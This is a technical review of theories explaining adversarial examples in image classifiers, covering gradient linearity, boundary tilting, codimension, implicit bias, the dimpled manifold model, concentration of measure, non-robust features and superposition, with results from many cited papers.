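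*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the original growth rate and tested the corrected version on trained networks. A unit with n inputs usually starts with weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. Substituting m = 1/√n into ε × m × n gives ε × √n, so the shift grows with the square root of the dimension rather than with the dimension itself. For ε = 0.007 and n = 150,528, the shift is 2.7, compared with about 0.007 for random signs. A shift of 2.7 is still large because the unit's output is itself of order 1 or less. The paper proved the square-root growth for nearly all ordinary feedforward designs at the start of training.

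To test whether the dependence on image size persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network on each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which determines the damage from FGSM, grew in proportion to √n, or about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Vulnerability grew with it, and only strong regularisation removed the dependence on image size.

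This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who enlarged their images and found no change. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a likely reason for the difference. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the part of the first-layer weights that is perpendicular to it. That part keeps its random starting values, and the trained network stays vulnerable in those directions. An image enlarged by copying pixels has 196,608 coordinates, but all such images lie in a subspace of 3,072 dimensions. The other 193,536 directions contain no data, so training leaves the weights there random.

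A linear support vector machine has no leftover starting weights, because its solution is the boundary with the smallest weights that separates the classes. The noise that Tanay and Griffin added to every pixel would also have penalised weights that differ greatly between neighbouring pixels. Melamed and colleagues proved that two changes have a similar effect on neural networks. The first is regularisation that shrinks all the weights at every step, which gradually erases the untrained part. The second is to draw the starting weights with a variance of 1/d² instead of the standard 1/d. This makes the leftover gradient so small that an attacker who uses only the empty directions needs a change comparable in length to the input.

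Leftover randomness can't fully explain adversarial examples. Vardi and colleagues proved that for some datasets, training itself tends to lead a network with one hidden layer to a solution that is vulnerable to small adversarial changes, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists.

### Linear regions along the attack path

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests near-linearity, the other part of the explanation, more directly. It presents an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one linear region to the next. The paper applies this algorithm to the line from a test image to its FGSM version, and to random changes of the same size.

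Sotoudeh and Thakur reasoned that, under the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same linear region. However, the lines connecting them crossed many regions. In a normally trained network, the FGSM lines crossed regions more densely than random lines did, by a median factor of 1.36, although the factor was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false, and that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions.

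The experiment refutes exact linearity over the step, but an attack needs only rough linearity. Random ReLU networks are the clearest example. Their gradients jump at every border between linear regions, yet Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step succeeds, because the jumps are small at the scale of the whole step. The count may be higher along the attack direction because a unit switches when its input passes zero, and an attack probably pushes the inputs of many units further than random noise does.

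The linear explanation doesn't require exact linearity, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how much the gradient changes along the path from the original image. On average, it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. This is the most serious evidence against rough linearity, but it is hard to interpret.

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, and softmax makes the loss nonlinear even when the logits are linear in the input. With two classes, the gradient then has a constant direction and a length proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. As p falls from 0.99 to 0.5 at the boundary, the gradient becomes fifty times as long. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so the change in length doesn't affect the perturbation.

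The total change in a logit depends only on the slope along the step, averaged over the path. Suppose the gradient of an MNIST network changes by 250% of its length in a random direction. Typically, only about 1/√784, or 1/28, of that change points along the step, so the slope along the step changes by about 9% of the gradient's length. Real changes in the gradient are not random and may well line up with the step, but a figure for the whole gradient doesn't show how much the slope along the step varies.

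Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide better evidence for linearity at this coarser scale. Across many CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, even to attacks that took many steps. They concluded that large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.5% of its range, slightly more than one of 256 brightness levels.

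The linear explanation works less well for larger steps. If the signs of the gradient stayed the same throughout the allowed range, PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every small step, would end up where FGSM does. In practice, PGD finds more errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but consider this its main difficulty, since the advantage of PGD suggests that local non-linearity is critical. The usual max-norm test distance of 8/255 is about six times the one that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, so a network could be close to linear over their steps and noticeably curved over the standard ones. Linearity also cannot be a sufficient cause of the errors, since Sotoudeh and Thakur found that steps crossed fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks than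 in ordinary ones.

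## Why the decision boundary runs close to the data

A boundary can separate two classes perfectly and still pass very close to every example. Take two training examples, (1, 0) in class "plus" and (−1, 0) in class "minus", and a linear classifier that answers "plus" when the score

x₁ + k x₂

is positive. Both examples have x₂ = 0, so their scores are 1 and −1 whatever k is, and the accuracy is always 100%. The margin is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

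margin = 1 / √(1 + k²)

With k = 0, the boundary is vertical, halfway between the examples, and the margin is 1. With k = 10, the margin is about 0.1, and with k = 100 it is 0.01. For k = 10, the shortest step across the boundary from (1, 0) ends at (0.99, −0.10). This step barely moves the example toward the other class, because nearly all of it is along x₂, a direction in which the data do not vary. Test examples from the same line could therefore never reveal the problem.

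### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin rejected the dot-product argument and attributed adversarial examples to this kind of tilt instead. They measure the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at its midpoint, at a right angle. In the example above, the nearest-centroid classifier is the one with k = 0.

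Reflecting an image through a flat boundary gives the nearest image with the opposite score. If the reflection of each class is exactly the other class, the classifier has no adversarial examples, because any change that reverses the score also produces a genuine member of the other class. For other cases, let i and j be the average images of the two classes and m(i) the reflection of i. Tanay and Griffin define the adversarial strength as

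strength = arctan( |j − m(i)| / |i − m(i)| )

The strength is 0° if the reflection of i coincides with j. It approaches 90° as the reflection gets very close to i, so that a tiny change reverses the score. When the boundary passes midway between the averages, the strength equals the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. For k = 10, the reflection of (1, 0) is (0.98, −0.20), and both calculations give 84.3°.

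Tilting a boundary toward a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications, and if the data vary a little, only a few change. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 across the boundary and 0.001 in the direction of the tilt. Turning the weights from 9° to 81° then reclassifies only 0.2% of the images. If the tilt is also perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the boundary moves about six times closer to those averages. As long as the data have directions of low variance, any linear classifier has a counterpart with almost the same accuracy and much stronger adversarial examples.

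Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilted boundary to overfitting. They returned to their artificial images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, on which a support vector machine had no adversarial examples. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels, so no classifier could expect an error below 2.5%. A regularised support vector machine, which is allowed to misclassify some training images, stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid classifier. An unregularised one fitted every noise image and tilted by 87°. Although it was linear, the adversarial changes that fooled it were faint, fine-grained noise, like those that fool GoogLeNet.

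On real digits, the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the angle also rose as regularisation weakened, from 4° at the strongest of seven levels to 83° at the weakest. An intermediate level gave the lowest test error, so some tilt improves accuracy. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights pointed mostly in directions of low variance. Tanay and Griffin conjecture that the adversarial examples of deep networks also come from a tilt that is caused by overfitting and can be avoided.

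In their last experiment, they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training. The test error was 1.2%, but the angle was 86° even at the level of regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Rescaling the principal components instead gave an error of 1.5%, an angle of about 90° and adversarial changes around 10⁻¹⁸ long. Random changes fooled that classifier too. A penalty on large weights therefore keeps the boundary away from the data only when the weights apply to the pixels themselves. Deep networks classify images by inner features, where distances can be very different from those between pixels.

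### The argument from codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a classifier can be accurate by being correct on the data manifold alone, but to withstand every change up to length ε, it must also be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with the full dimension of the input space, however few dimensions the manifold has, just as the insulation around a thin wire fills a volume. Each increase in the manifold's codimension gives an attacker another direction for leaving the manifold, one in which the training data contain no examples.

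Balls of radius ε around the training examples can cover the manifold yet fill very little of this tube. Suppose the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training examples in a square grid just close enough for the balls to cover it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube in d dimensions. This is no restriction in three dimensions, where π/d exceeds 1, but the bound is 0.1% for d = 3,072. For a 20-dimensional sheet and the same d, it is about 10⁻²⁰. The fraction is so small because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer surface, and a point there is within ε of a training example only if the example is almost directly beneath it.

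The bound shows what the data leave undetermined, and it would matter most for a method that behaved arbitrarily outside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't behave arbitrarily there, because it copies the label of the closest training example. Moving away from a flat sheet at a right angle adds the same amount to the squared distance to every example on it, so the closest example on the sheet stays the same. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two parallel sheets of dimension k, a method with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust.

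One experiment trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, padded with extra coordinates that were always zero. Each extra coordinate raises the codimension, which is the number of dimensions in the space minus the number in the data, but the best possible margin remains 1. Averaged over 20 training runs, the networks became steadily less robust to altered inputs as the codimension grew, while a nearest-neighbour classifier remained accurate on the same inputs. High codimension therefore allows the boundary to come close to the data, but whether it does depends on the learning method.

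### Weights that training never changes

Gradient descent would never correct k in the two-example case. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and x₂ is zero in both examples, so the weight on x₂ keeps its starting value. The weight on x₁ grows, which reduces the tilt, but it grows more and more slowly as the loss approaches zero.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and fixed output weights. The data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input directions empty. The perpendicular part of each unit's weights stays random, because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs. Take any input in the subspace that switches on a of the m units. With standard starting weights, the part of the network's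 gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

√( (a/m) × ℓ/(2d) )

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). If half the units are on and nearly all directions are empty, this is about 0.5. More training data from the same subspace would not reduce it.

A slope of 0.5 is steep compared with the outputs of a trained network. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as the output grows, so training practically stops once the output for the hardest examples reaches about (log d)². A typical input has length about √d if its coordinates are of order 1. In high dimensions, the step needed to bring the output to zero should therefore be short compared with the input.

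A steep slope alone does not guarantee that the label changes, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perpendicular change that reverses the output N(x). Its length is at most

8√2 × |N(x)| × (m/a′) × √(d/ℓ)

where a′ is the number of active units that push the output the other way. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the necessary length differs. Raising the share of empty directions from 10% to nearly 100% shortens the bound by a factor of about three.

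The bound is too loose to predict a real margin. If a quarter of the units push the other way, it is about 45 times the output. The proof also requires far more empty directions than hidden units, which limits the network to fewer than ten hidden units for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The result about the slope doesn't have this restriction.

The paper's two remedies are smaller starting weights, which reduce the perpendicular slope proportionally, and a weight penalty. A penalty of strength λ multiplies what is left of the starting weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step of size η. With the common values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and inputs of d = 3,072 dimensions, about 87,000 steps would reduce the slope to 1/√d, the level at which an attacker needs a change comparable in length to the input. Image classifiers often train with such penalties for nearly that long, although the step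 size usually shrinks during training, and they remain vulnerable, so leftover starting weights are unlikely to be the only cause.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The boundary moved away from the data for unrestricted attacks and for attacks in the empty directions, but it hardly moved for attacks within the 32 dimensions.

Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other directions account for the remaining 5%, so training gets at least a weak signal in them. Real data manifolds are also curved, so a direction that leads away from the data at one image may run along the data at another. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

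### A preference for small weights

Training can also bring the boundary close in directions that it does change. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* starts from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about ReLU networks that already classify every training example correctly. If training continues in infinitely small steps, the weights turn toward a solution of this problem: find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class. (Strictly, they approach a stationary point, which need not be the best solution.)

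For a linear classifier, the smallest weights put the boundary as far from the data as possible, and in the two-example case they give k = 0. A hidden layer can reverse this. Vardi and colleagues illustrate it with d training examples at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half of them in each class. Consider two networks with one hidden unit per example:

- In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1, so it responds only to its own example.
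- In the fragile network, unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias.

Both networks give every training example a score of exactly 1 for its class, but the fragile one has smaller weights. In the fragile network, every example is close to switching on all the other units. Moving an example slightly toward all the examples of the opposite class at once switches on d/2 units, each only slightly, and their effects add up. For d = 3,072, a change of length 1.4 is enough to reach the decision boundary, while in the robust network no change shorter than 27.7 alters the classification.

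The general theorem covers networks of any width whose training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. It uses a single vector, which is the sum of all m examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, rescaled to a length of order √(d/m). Subtracting this vector from any example of the plus class, or adding it to any example of the minus class, reverses the network's answer. For random inputs, the proof covers only about √d training examples. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, a single short change still reversed the network's answer on at least 92% of them, and networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally vulnerable.

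This theorem covers training examples, but *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for new examples drawn from clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The bias towards small weights makes the network accurate on new examples, even if it has far more weights than training examples. It also makes the network vulnerable to changes much shorter than √d, although a network that resists changes of order √d exists. The harmful change depends only on the data distribution, so it works on every network that training could produce.

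*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) followed gradient descent from small starting weights instead of analysing its end point. When the data form k clusters in d dimensions with perpendicular centres, each hidden unit learns roughly the average of all the cluster centres in one class. An input from one cluster matches only one of the centres in that average, so it gets a low score, while an attacker can move the input away from all of them at once. The boundary therefore lies about √(d/k) from each centre. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, that distance is 17.5, whereas a boundary halfway between two centres would be 39 away.

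More detailed labels solve the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues proved that if a network is trained to identify clusters, which are merged into classes only afterwards, the margin is again of order √d. Finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the proofs assume that the clusters are almost perpendicular, so they may not apply to photographs of cats and dogs, which share many features.

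### The dimpled manifold model

A flat, tilted boundary crosses a line of data only once, but real classes alternate in complicated ways along the data manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe what the boundary might then look like. The two-example classifier can be adapted to show it. Replace x₁ in the score by a wavy function g(x₁) that equals 1 at every "plus" example and −1 at every "minus" example:

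g(x₁) + k x₂

The boundary is now x₂ = −g(x₁)/k. With k = 10, it runs 0.1 below every "plus" example and 0.1 above every "minus" example. It stays close to the data everywhere, with a shallow dimple at each group of examples.

According to Shamir and colleagues, training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, above the data in some places and below them in others. Each step pushes it toward the examples it misclassifies, so it soon clings to the manifold. It then slowly forms dimples that put it on the correct side of each example. The network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, so shallow dimples and gentle bends are enough to separate neighbouring examples of different classes. For the same reason, a tiny perpendicular step changes the answer. Such a step looks like noise because it leads away from all natural images, including those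 of the target class.

The model also offers an explanation for an odd result from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class it had been altered to resemble, and the network still classified many ordinary images correctly. In the example with k = 10, altered cats might lie 0.2 below the data with the label "guacamole", and altered guacamoles 0.2 above with the label "cat". If the new boundary stays 0.1 from these images, on the side facing the original data, it passes below the real cats and above the real guacamoles, just as the first network's boundary did.

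Shamir and colleagues saw the two phases clearly when they trained a small network on data from a line in a square or a flat sheet in a cube. In high dimensions, they could measure only distances. For a ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary was already short before training, fell quickly during the first few passes through the data, and then fluctuated.

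To test whether attacks leave the manifold, they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They compared unrestricted PGD attacks with attacks confined to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. The first two columns of numbers below give the length of a change divided by the length of its part along the manifold.

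| Dataset (Shamir and colleagues) | Ratio for a random change | Ratio for an unrestricted attack | Length of attack along the manifold, relative to unrestricted | Length of perpendicular attack, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

An attack confined to the manifold had to be about four to six times as long as an unrestricted one, while an attack that avoided the manifold was barely longer. These results are weaker support for a dimpled boundary than they appear, because much simpler geometry predicts nearly the same lengths. Almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks pointed more along the manifold than random changes do. If the boundary is flat, confining an attack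 to the manifold lengthens it by exactly the ratio of the unrestricted attack's length to the length of its component along the manifold, which is close to the measured increase. The measurements therefore fit a flat boundary with no special orientation about as well as they fit a dimpled one.

The autoencoder is also too crude to show that the boundary stays close to the manifold. The paper reports an average distance between an image and its reconstruction of 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted adversarial changes had lengths of only about 0.3 and 0.15. Shamir and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't explain why adversarial examples so often fool networks with different designs and training data.

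### Predictions that separate the explanations

All of these explanations imply that the boundary lies close to the data, but they differ on the direction of the shortest step to it and on what would make that step longer.

| Explanation | Direction of the short step | What should lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted tilt | Directions of low variance | Regularisation that acts on pixel distances |
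| Untrained weights | Directions without data | Smaller starting weights or a weight penalty |
| Preference for small weights | Combinations of training examples | More detailed labels |
| Dimpled manifold | Perpendicular to the manifold | Deeper dimples |

One way to test whether the short step across the boundary depends on leftover starting weights or on the training data is to try the same step on a network with different starting weights. The step should fool both networks if it depends on the data, but if it depends on the starting weights, the second network should be vulnerable in a different direction. Szegedy and colleagues found that the smallest changes seldom transferred between MNIST networks trained on different images, but enlarged changes in the same directions often did. A mixture of the two causes would produce this pattern.

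Smaller starting weights should remove the leftover slope without weakening the preference for small weights, and Li and colleagues' proof requires the starting weights to be small. Melamed and colleagues' MNIST experiment fits this prediction, since smaller starting weights helped only when the attacker could leave the data's subspace.

The explanations also differ on when the boundary gets close to the data. Leftover weights make the network steep before training starts and cannot make it steeper afterwards, whereas a boundary that clings to the data should move closer during training. On CIFAR-10, the boundary moved closer in both Shamir and colleagues' experiment and De Palma and colleagues' measurements. De Palma and colleagues saw little change on MNIST, so the starting weights could account for more of the effect there.

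A final test is to keep the training method and change the data. *Discussion and Author Responses*, a 2019 reply from Ilyas and colleagues to comments on their work, describes a modified image set on which ordinary training gives a fairly robust network. Nothing in standard training, therefore, is enough to cause vulnerability on every dataset. Overfitting and the preference for small weights are consistent with this result, because their effects depend on how the data are arranged. The result is harder to reconcile with leftover weights as the main cause, since the modified images presumably vary as little as the originals in most directions.

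## Errors on the data manifold and other explanations of adversarial examples

The codimension argument and the dimpled manifold model both place adversarial examples off the data manifold, where the network has no training examples. If that were the whole explanation, an accurate network would make no errors on the manifold close to typical data. Nobody can check this exactly for photographs, because the manifold of natural images has no known equation. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduces a synthetic dataset whose manifold has a known equation.

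### Two concentric spheres

The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. An attacker can stay on the data manifold by taking a small gradient step and then rescaling the point to its original length, which also keeps the correct answer the same.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. This is very close for this sphere, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Adversarial examples can therefore exist on the data manifold. They depended on the dimension, since the attack found none when the same procedure used fewer than 100 dimensions.

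A network with squared units shows how such errors go unnoticed. After a rotation of the coordinates, it answers "inner" whenever

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

and it is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the αs. At a random point no α gets much weight, and the average stays below 1 even if many αs are too large. An attacker moves the point's length into the coordinates where α is too large. In a network trained on a million points, most of the αs were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. With an unlimited supply of points, training found a perfect solution.

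### Concentration of measure

The errors are so close because of concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spheres. A typical coordinate of a random point is only about 1/√500 = 0.045, for the same reason that a random step makes little progress toward a boundary. So whichever point on the sphere is taken as the north pole, almost every other point lies near the equator, with 99% of the surface within 0.12 of it.

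Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the unit sphere wrong, and that these errors are as far as possible from the other points. The errors then form a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, this cap is small and begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must extend down to a height of 0.10 to cover 1%. Nearly all the other points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.1 from an error.

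Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limits every classifier, whatever its design. In n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 500, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million, so making the classifier ten thousand times as accurate only doubles the distance. They compared the limit with 60 networks of three designs at various stages of training. All came close to it, which means that their errors were about as far away as the geometry allows.

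The bound relies on the sphere extending equally in all directions, which natural images do not. MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Gilmer and colleagues cut across the direction of greatest variance to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would allow errors five times as far away, so something other than geometry must bring them closer.

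The low intrinsic dimension of images weakens the argument further. Estimates for CIFAR-10 go up to 26, and on a sphere in 26 dimensions the limit for a 1% error rate would be nearly half the radius. With a limit that large, concentration on the manifold could hardly explain why invisible changes cause errors.

### Attacks on and off an image manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran the test on images. They first made a dataset by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. This dataset's manifold is known exactly, because a few numbers determine each image. For handwritten characters, clothing and celebrity faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate image generator for each class. Each generator includes an autoencoder that encodes an image as ten numbers.

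The on-manifold attack changes the code instead of the pixels. It searches for a change of at most 0.3 to each number in the code that makes the network misclassify the decoded picture. Each generator produces only one class, so the correct label should stay the same. For example, the attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. A standard PGD attack on the pixels produced changes that looked like random noise.

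For the letters, Stutz and colleagues searched for the point on the manifold closest to each standard adversarial example, and it was almost always the original picture. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle. As with the dimpled manifold measurements, we can infer little about the cause from this alone, since random changes also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

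Varying the amount of training data gives better evidence. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, although the relationship was weaker for images of clothing, where the generated pictures were less realistic. The success rate of standard attacks barely changed. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker finds by searching. Training on these examples also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images.

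Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, reached a compatible result. Ordinary margins often predicted test accuracy poorly, but margins that took an approximate data manifold into account generally predicted it better than any other margin measure.

The spheres also fit this pattern, because the errors on them are ordinary errors that get farther from typical points as the error rate falls. But a sphere has codimension one, whereas an attacker can move off an image manifold in thousands of directions. Training on more images from the same manifold apparently does little to protect against attacks in those directions.

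### Useful but fragile patterns

Leaving the manifold does not explain why the network's answer changes there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attack alters small patterns that help to classify ordinary images. People don't notice these patterns, but the network learns them because training rewards the use of any pattern that improves accuracy, whether it is a faint texture or a pair of ears.

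Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are useful but not robustly useful. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f from images to numbers. It is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the permitted distance, to make y × f(x) as small as possible.

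Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. If both are normally distributed and vary independently, a classifier using only A gets 84% of inputs right, and one using only B gets 98%. The most accurate linear classifier gives B forty times as much weight as A and gets 98.7% right, but the centre of each class is then only 0.125 from the boundary. Ignoring B would increase that distance to 1 but reduce accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries have the same geometry, except that here the tilt improves accuracy.

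Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by training on adversarial images with wrong labels, an experiment that the dimpled manifold model tries to explain. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image toward a wrong class and gave it that label. If the alterations were meaningless, a new network trained on these images should learn nothing useful about unaltered images.

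With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a second version, all the images of one class received the same wrong label, so their visible content was now misleading. Accuracy on ordinary test images was still 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

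A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits the shared-patterns explanation better than the dimpled manifold model. They trained five network designs on the second version, and the designs that learned most from it were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often. Networks of different designs would be vulnerable to the same changes if they used the same fragile patterns.

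### Leakage and bugs

One objection is that a network trained on the random labels could still learn from robust features. At first, a robust feature has no relation to a randomly chosen label, but the attack pushes it slightly toward the value typical of that label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random version, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test images, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. After training on the second version, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore the stronger evidence for fragile features.

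Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples use no such patterns. He changed the attack to fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still answered correctly. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A new network also learned almost nothing about the true classes from these examples. After training on them with their wrong labels, it classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on ordinary PGD examples.

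Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, it failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels had evidently brought the boundary close to the images. Li and colleagues saw a milder effect on CIFAR-10 in their 2020 tests of proposed causes. They removed the training images that ten small networks had all misclassified, and a deeper network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack.

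*Discussion and Author Responses* agreed that bugs exist too, and said that the feature account was never meant to rule them out. That left open how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by training four more copies of each network from different starting weights. They count an adversarial example for the original network as a bug if it hardly changes the copies' average output. Their scale runs from 0 for no change to about 1 for the typical difference between real images of the two classes. The table counts successful attacks below 0.10 as bugs.

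| Max-norm limit (Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | Accuracy under attack, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks exploit bugs specific to one network, while nearly all attacks at the usual test distance of 8/255 also affect copies of that network. Sharpness-aware training, which favours weights that can change a little without raising the loss, removed many of the bugs but did not make the fragile features harder to change. Attacks needed an average Euclidean change of 0.38 to alter those features, with or without this training.

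Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured examples made with Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the original label 86% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

The same measure casts doubt on the modified images that had seemed to make ordinary training robust. A network trained on Crawford and colleagues' version of these images was 42.2% accurate under changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for standard training. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited fragile features, so the network had learned such features even from images designed to exclude them.

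*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests why fragile features are hard to leave out. Some respond to artefacts of the dataset, but others respond to small patterns that accompany robust features, so a picture that contains the robust feature usually contains the fragile one too.

### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 values can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can represent 100 features along directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that each active feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it. Normally only a few features are active at once, so the interference is small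 enough for a negative bias to suppress.

An attacker can change a target feature's activation by activating many other features that overlap with it. If feature i overlaps with the target by εᵢ and the attacker activates it by δᵢ, the target's activation changes by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with the target by 0.2 in magnitude, which is about typical for 100 evenly spread directions in 20 dimensions. Activating each by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, changes the target's activation by 0.99, about as much as switching it fully on. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' dot-product argument applied to features instead of pixels.

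Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 such networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so the influence ran in both directions.

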